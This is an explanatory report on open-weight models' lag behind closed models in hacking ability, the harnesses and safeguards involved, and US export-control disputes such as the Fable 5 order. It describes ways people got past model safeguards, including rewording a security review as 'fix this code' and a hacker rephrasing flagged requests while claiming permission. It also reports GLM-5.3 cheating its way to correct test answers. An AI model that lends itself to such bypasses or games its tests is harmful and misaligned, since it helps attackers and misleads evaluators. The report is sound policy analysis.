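The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking tasks in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight would normally need an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task.

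The other tests were cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break through step by step. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. On the range it got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has few ranges, and a model that stalls on a range may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep to a long plan. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the range it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not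 been among the leaders when it was released.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also tested GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model matched Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on hacking. In overall ability it matched only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the same model only 3.4 months behind in general ability. These estimates differ too much to show whether open models trail more in hacking than in other areas.

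By October the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares it with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

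The gap of six to seven months in Barry's title looks wider than AISI's because it is counted differently. Closed models first passed 160 in April, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, about four months later. By October the best closed models had reached 171.

| Source | Test | Open model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months at release |
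| AISI | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months at release |
| AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months at release |
| CAISI | Its own set of hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months at release |
| Barry | Index of several tests | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months in October |

AISI warned in July that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Two Chinese models soon provided evidence on this question.

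### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 for hosted use on 16 July, and a week later the two institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The tester gives the model a flaw to turn into an exploit in stages. The model must make the engine run the faulty code, crash the engine, read and write memory at will, take control of what the engine does next, and finally run code of the model's choosing, which is called arbitrary code execution and is what an attacker wants.

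Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. Kimi K3's points came from the earlier stages. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones". It reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate of anything from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is firmer evidence that Kimi K3 was well behind.

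*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in three of ten attempts. Kimi K3 first completed it just over three months later, but had not yet caught up on arbitrary code execution in ExploitBench.

Which of these matters more depends on the attacker. A spy trying to break into one up-to-date phone needs full exploits, but Sanabria argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that flaws several years old still work well for criminals. For them the network attack is the better guide, and a success rate of one in ten may be enough, since seven attempts give a better than even chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent.

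But the range is easier to attack than a real company's network. The tester gives the model its first foothold, nobody is defending the network, and setting off alarms has no consequences. The two institutes therefore limited their conclusion to small and weakly defended networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed in March that attacks by AI models were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

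GLM-5.3 closed much of the gap in exploits within a month. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe it as strong, like Mythos Preview, at building complete exploits on its own. The Decoder had suggested that distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. Anthropic had seen nobody try to distil Mythos, so Z.ai probably did not copy GLM-5.3's exploit skill directly from it.

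*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a more realistic test, in which Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 work from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. One let a web page steal files from any visitor's computer. This goes further than Xiao and colleagues' test, in which Mythos Preview attacked only the JavaScript engine.

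On other tests, GLM-5.3 is further behind closed models or ahead of them. The AI security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the leading closed models did better. On CyberGym, which tests how well models reason about vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so there is no lag by that measure alone.

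### The software around the model

A model that hacks needs a program, called a harness, to pass it files, run its commands and show it the results. Scores therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and Riegler and colleagues show how much the harness can contribute. They planted nine flaws in a program and searched for them with a model of only 1.2 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. Their harness looked for suspicious patterns in the code, supplied a hand-written collection of exploits, and ran the program to check for memory errors.

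The full system found all nine flaws. Without the hand-made parts, the same model caused no crash that confirmed a flaw, and it named the right line of code for only two. Most of the system's ability came from the people who wrote the harness, which shows that engineers' skill can be mistaken for a model's ability in a test. The experiment does not show that tiny models are dangerous, because finding planted flaws with a harness designed for them is much easier than searching Firefox.

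Riegler and colleagues also cite AgentFlow, a system that rewrites its own harness to improve it. Published harnesses using the same model scored from 20% to 80% on one benchmark of 89 tasks. AgentFlow and an open-weight model then found ten zero-days in a widely used web browser, two of which let an attacker escape the sandbox. The search used 192 graphics processors for a week, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $130,000 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour.

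A model's measured performance also depends on how much text it may produce before the tester stops it. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a budget of ten million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. The increase is larger than many differences between models, so an attacker who gives an older model a large budget may outperform one who gives a newer model a small budget. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup for them.

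Benchmarks that check only the final answer can also overstate a model's skill, because they count correct answers reached by cheating. In separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 cheated to reach some correct answers, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

### What an attacker can use in practice

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards before comparing those models with Kimi K3, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards.

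The open models had weak safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks but complied when AISI asked again. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

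For an attacker, the lag may be much shorter than the tests suggest, because the fair comparison is between an open model that follows instructions and whichever closed model the attacker can get to comply. The attackers Anthropic described in September had not used its Fable or Mythos models, but by then they could download GLM-5.3.

Hardware, however, limits who can run Kimi K3. Its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and an accelerator such as Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 15 of them just to hold the weights, which in practice means two servers with eight each. At the same assumed $4 an hour per accelerator, the two servers cost about $1,500 a day, which would put off a hobbyist but not a ransomware gang.

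An attacker may not need their own servers to use an open-weight model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that lets other companies run the model for customers. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's models. The main advantage of owning the hardware is secrecy, because a hosting company can see what its customers ask for.

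A developer can also weaken a model's hacking ability before publishing it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Tests of the published model therefore understate what Moonshot can build. Anyone with the weights could try to train the missing knowledge back in, though that probably takes more work than removing a model's refusals.

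### Signs of harm

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has long thought that people exaggerate the danger of open models. In his April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he still admitted that an open model as strong as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares. In early October he went further and wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". As evidence, he wrote that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed.

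Within weeks, there was a burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, including in the software-development platform GitLab, that people called "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a period in which the whole industry would have to spend heavily to change how it maintains software.

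Lambert treated the most alarming forecasts as predictions that events could refute, and quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminals' hands would be "an actual disaster". A month without a disaster is some evidence against that forecast. WannaCry came only 28 days after the EternalBlue leak, so a month is long enough for a catastrophe if somebody has a self-spreading tool ready. It is much too short to rule out slower harm, which investigators may not notice for many months.

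Black October is weak evidence too. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, which is often good news, and it doesn't show whether the finder used an open model, a closed one or none. Lambert doubts that thefts from cryptocurrency companies are a good measure of new harm, because that industry has been losing money to hackers for years. As of September, Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of zero-days and little sign that attackers routinely made them with AI.

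Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off OpenAI's models when they broke into its systems in July, according to The Decoder. Lambert argues that open models help to balance attack and defence. He adds that somebody with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to plant it on a website for victims to visit.

### Months for models, years for exploits

Half of the exploits in RAND's study stayed secret for more than five years, while open models catch up with closed ones in months. These two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that AI capabilities spread ten times faster than hacking tools.

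RAND measured how long a particular flaw stays unknown. An exploit stays secret until somebody finds that flaw among all the others in the same software, whereas the lag behind an AI model ends as soon as any other model reaches the same score, however its developer got there. The equivalent for hacking tools would be the time between one state being able to break into an up-to-date iPhone and another being able to, using any flaws at all. Nobody has measured that, but the suspected Russian group that used Coruna had DarkSword within about six months. If we measured both in the same way, hacking tools and AI models might spread at fairly similar speeds.

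A patch reduces an exploit's value for everyone who has it, but when an open model catches up with a closed one, many more people gain the same hacking ability and nobody loses it. Intelligence agencies also hide their exploits, while AI companies sell access to their models and publish their benchmark scores, so a rival knows what is possible and roughly how good its own model has to be.

A model that can find old flaws shortens the lives of exploits that rely on them. RAND's figures imply that an exploit had about a 13.5% chance of losing its secrecy in a year, or 7% in any six months. When Z.ai and its partners tested GLM-5.3, they found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high risk. Some were in Android, Windows and macOS, and many had gone unnoticed for years. An agency secretly relying on one of those flaws would have lost its exploit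 to a model that anyone could soon download.

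## Export controls on AI models and the dispute over denial or preparation

The United States has twice applied export law to AI models themselves. In January 2025 it issued a general rule on model weights but withdrew it before any company had to comply. An order it issued against a single company in June 2026 lasted 18 days.

### The rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send certain model weights to many countries. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the requirement covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more calculations. An H100, the standard Nvidia chip for AI at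 the time, does about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision most developers train with. If a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, reaching the threshold takes about 32,000 H100s running for three months.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also covered model weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, and models altered by further training. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could still move their weights to most places without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met security standards. BIS warned cloud companies to ask foreign customers training such models whether they planned to transfer the weights to their home country.

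Open-weight models were exempt, since a licence makes no sense for a file that anyone can download. BIS also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. Each time a company like Moonshot published a stronger open model, more closed models would have become exempt. Because open models trail closed ones by only months, the rule would have covered only the newest closed models.

Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration told its officers not to enforce it and announced that it would withdraw it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the requirements burdensome and objected that they downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement, but in June 2026 the control list still had no entry for model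 weights. Nobody had to apply for a licence to export weights under the rule, so there is no record of how well it would have worked.

### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the defensive programme that already had access to Mythos Preview.

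Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. The order applied inside and outside the United States, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

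The department's letter did not describe its concern in detail. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had found several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

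Anthropic had an interest in that result, but an outside expert gave a similar account. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

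If she is right, the order addressed a very small increase in risk. Officials may not have known that in June, when a large technology company told them that somebody had got past the safeguards on a very strong public model. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and that a frontier model is exactly the sort of dual-use capability they exist for. But that argument applies equally to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which found the same flaws and stayed on sale. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or motivated by extreme hawkishness.

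On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to:

- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
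- tell the government quickly about serious ways around the safeguards;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with other companies on a voluntary standard for testing.

CyberScoop describes the outcome as an agreement between the company and the Commerce Department. Fortune (2026) interpreted the company's promise of early access as an attempt to avoid another delayed release. The government had gained early access to future models without passing a law or issuing a general rule. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent law that applies equally to every frontier developer.

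### Defining the item

Licensing officers struggled with intrusion software because the Wassenaar entry depends on what "specially designed" means. The 2025 weights rule avoided this problem by setting a threshold for training computation, which a developer can calculate. But a model's skill at hacking depends on much besides training computation. Distillation adds ability with little extra computation, and a good harness can make the same weights far more capable. A model trained mainly on protein data might cross the threshold without being able to write an exploit.

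The Commerce Department's June 2026 order named two products instead of defining a category, so Anthropic knew exactly what it covered, but other developers could not tell which of their models might be next. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The scale would rate how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. A scale written mostly by the companies under review needs outside checking, but it would at least give officials a stated reason to act or hold back.

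The legal tool was an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department relied on a section about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. Yet the department restricted every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The EU's catch-all control for surveillance tools has the opposite weakness, since officials must establish so much to apply it that no member state is known to have used it.

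### Remote use

Governments disagree about whether a spyware vendor exports anything when it keeps its product on a server. The Commerce Department's order assumed that a company exports a model when a foreigner sends the model a question and gets an answer.

American law comes close with its "deemed export" rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But the rule requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

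One reply is that a customer can extract a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. Harvard Law Review responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. That is a good answer on the law as written, though distilling a model may be easier than reconstructing source code.

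The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that the government might also be able to treat each of a model's answers as controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a controlled item. Just Security likewise argues that a foreign adversary may not need a model's weights if a public website gives it the controlled information. On this theory, a detailed explanation of how to write an exploit would be the export, much as it is under the Wassenaar entry for the technology behind intrusion software. But the June letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

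The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects. The government lifted the order a week later, which made this legal question much less urgent but did not settle it.

Hosted access is much easier to control in practice than a sold product. Anthropic could switch off two models within hours, while nobody could have switched off the FinFisher spyware that had reached Turkey. Checking users' nationality is harder. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for such checks. A nationality check would stop an honest engineer in Toronto much more reliably than a criminal who has stolen an American company's access key.

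### Harm to defenders

Security professionals protested within two days. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. It had more than 40 signers by that Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media later counted more than 100. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states may regulate their AI companies but calls for a more grounded and transparent process.

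Moussouris had seen a similar dispute as a member of the American expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar entry and won its exemptions for defenders. She argues that a defender has to ask a model to fix a file, explain why the fix matters and write a test that confirms it works. The Amazon paper made the same requests. Any change that stopped the model from answering those requests would make it worse at repairing software, while attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models that American export controls don't reach.

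Her argument about the capability is strong. The claim that the order seriously hurt defenders in June is weaker, partly because the protesters also argued that many weaker models could find the same flaws. If so, a defender who lost Fable 5 for 18 days could have used one of those models. Glasswing partners would have lost more, because they needed Mythos 5 for work that Fable 5's safeguards block. But the order did not cover Anthropic's other models, so these partners presumably still had Mythos Preview. Nobody seems to have measured how much the order hurt defenders.

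The settlement had a lasting drawback. Anthropic admits that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In 2015, by contrast, the security industry got the draft American rule on intrusion software withdrawn before it took effect.

### What followed

By the time Fable 5 returned, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, to only about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Steptoe notes that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

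The White House has since worked on a voluntary framework for testing new models' hacking abilities before release. Tech Brew reports that it covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, and that insiders had not made clear what "state of the art" means. One likely reason for leaving out open-weight models is that anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so reviewing them would achieve little. The framework therefore applies to the companies that are already easiest to control.

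American officials have turned to other tools against Chinese open models. In July 2026 the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford closed systems towards Chinese models.

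### Chips as a physical control point

The weights of the strongest open-weight models fit on one large portable drive. But the 32,000 H100 chips needed to train a model at the threshold of the 2025 rule would fill a large data centre, and the chips alone would draw about 22 megawatts. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, using machines that only one company, based in the Netherlands, can build. A government can therefore license chips at the factory, count them in a data centre and seize them at a port.

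The 2025 rule set a quota of chips for most countries, which makes sense only because people cannot copy chips. Under the rule, an approved cloud company could put no more than 7% of its controlled chips in any one country outside the United States and certain allies.

Smuggling can substantially weaken controls on physical goods such as AI chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with the name of a made-up company. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing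 its chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported.

If all 140,000 smuggled chips had been working H100s in one place, they could have trained about four models at the 2025 threshold at the same time. But smuggled chips arrive in scattered lots, and training a large model requires thousands of them wired together. Delivering 140,000 chips in lots of 100 takes 1,400 successful trips, and customs officers have a chance to catch someone on each one. The number of chips that get past export controls is therefore proportional to the smugglers' effort, while a single successful theft of model weights can end their secrecy completely in one evening.

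Companies can also get around the controls without smuggling, by renting chips in foreign data centres, which is why BIS wanted cloud companies to question their customers. Governments also change the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", noting that the Trump administration dropped the 2025 rule and later relaxed controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200.

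Chips matter most for training a model and for running it at scale. Two servers can hold even the largest open-weight model, so chip controls do little to stop one criminal group from using a model someone else has published.

### The case for denial

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They wanted states to keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and rogue states, somewhat as they do with the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They proposed that great powers instead deter one another, with each able to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance.

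The argument for denial starts from the claim that some AI abilities help attackers more than defenders. Power grids and water systems often run old software that their owners patch slowly, so a widely available hacking model would do more harm than good. After the EternalBlue leak, for example, WannaCry hit machines whose owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released two months earlier. But defenders gain from the same models, so the balance depends on how quickly people install fixes.

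Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also hold that dangerous abilities depend on scarce resources that a state can guard. They want governments to know where advanced chips are, build location checks into them, stop smuggling, and protect model weights from theft. The comparison with uranium works for chips but fails for weights, which anyone can copy. Controls on chips also weaken over time, because developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. To keep the controls effective, a government would have to regulate ever smaller groups of chips, and would eventually have to monitor ordinary businesses.

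Finally, denial requires other states with strong AI developers to take part, and in hacking that cooperation did not come in time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order, and by September anyone could download the much stronger GLM-5.3. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that China does not want to arm terrorists either, and that the Soviet Union helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Denial may still work for abilities that no open model has yet, and the case for trying it is stronger where society would take many years to build a defence.

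A Lawfare article published after the June order argues against a different kind of denial, meant to keep the United States ahead by reserving its best models for itself. Chinese companies' progress undermines that aim more directly than it undermines the aim of keeping models from terrorists. But it undermines both once the companies that catch up publish their models' weights.

### Using the lead to prepare

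Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in April 2025 that nonproliferation is the wrong approach to the misuse of AI. A new capability is expensive for the first developer to reach it, but the cost then falls fast, so others will reach it despite legal restrictions. Preventing this would require increasingly intrusive government controls. But the high initial cost also means that few others have a dangerous capability for some time after a leading developer does. Toner calls this warning period an adaptation buffer and argues that society should use it to build defences, for example by improving screening at companies that make DNA to order or by fixing software flaws.

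Her argument depends on the buffer being long enough and on people using it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is close to a direct test of this. The company gave the model to several dozen organisations in April 2026 so that they could fix flaws first, and later expanded the programme to about 200 members. GLM-5.3's weights were public after about five months, sooner than the low end of the estimate by Anthropic's staff.

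The repairs went slowly. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. After seven months, about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. At that rate of 31 a month, fixing the rest would take 13 years.

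That is not a forecast, because maintainers may fix flaws faster as they get used to the volume, and they may fix the most serious ones first. Some fixes may also be missing from the ledger, and large members of the programme may have repaired flaws in their own products that were never listed there. But a fix on the ledger does not mean that a hospital has installed it. The counts suggest that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and reports from a much better model give them more work without giving them more hours to do it.

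Toner's position still holds in a weaker form. If Anthropic had released everything in April, attackers would have left fewer flaws alone than the 217 that were repaired. The head start would have been more useful if the programme had supplied people to write and test repairs as well as the model that found the flaws. Those who most needed help, such as a small water utility with old equipment, were also the least likely to be members.

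A developer can let preparation begin before it announces a model by warning software maintainers while the model is still in training. Governments can extend the time available through chip controls and better protection of model weights. Denial and preparation therefore overlap more than the titles of the papers defending them suggest, since Toner considers a delay useful as long as somebody uses it to prepare.

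### Preparing because denial has failed

Two weeks after the June order, the journalist Tom Uren wrote that the buffer had already run out. He drew on a hacker's working files, which the malware researchers at OALABS had obtained. The hacker, a young man in Addis Ababa, had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He gave vague instructions, and Claude looked for exposed services, wrote exploit code and collected the data. The hacker's security was so poor that he edited his CV, which included his full name, on a computer he was using for attacks.

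The safeguards hardly hindered the hacker. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request less aggressively and stressed that he had permission to test the system. Uren concludes that a model cannot tell legitimate testing from crime without knowing the user's intent. He adds that the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer, and that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He argues that governments should prepare for a time when everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and focus on securing public and private computer systems.

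The case is good evidence that someone with little skill can now carry out ordinary break-ins, which the earlier trade in leaked tools made possible only for short periods. It is weaker evidence that controls are pointless. The hacker used hosted models, so the developers had a record of his requests and could have closed his accounts. Uren himself says open models could not yet run whole campaigns on their own when he wrote, and a model at the level of Mythos 5 needs more than a desktop computer for now. Judging by the Glasswing ledger, securing every system is at least as difficult as guarding a few models.

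Uren's view of ordinary policing also suggests that delay has some value. In the same newsletter, he argues that police operations against malware distribution networks are worthwhile even though the malware often comes back. Bumblebee returned five months after police disrupted it, and another program returned within three. He compares the work to mowing a lawn, and says it forces criminals to spend time rebuilding and makes them more suspicious of each other. He could reply that police can raid a network again, while nobody can recall a published model, which is a fair distinction but applies only after publication.

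### The control points that remain

The lawyer Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between Uren and the supporters of denial. He accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The cases so far give a rough idea of what those chokepoints could be.

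| Control point | What a government can do there | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | License, count and seize them | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, more efficient training |
| Weights before publication | Require strong security and restrict transfers | Theft, distillation, a rival's release |
| Hosted access | Make the company refuse or cut off users | False identities, stolen keys, other providers |
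| Companies that host open models | Threaten sanctions or liability | Running the model on one's own servers |
| Weights after publication | Almost nothing | Anyone can keep and share a copy |

American law covers the first four of these to differing degrees. Chinese law covers the point that matters most for open-weight models, since Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest. In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such restrictions would apply before publication, when controls on weights can still work. China would have its own reasons for imposing them, and its companies would lose the commercial benefits of giving their models away.
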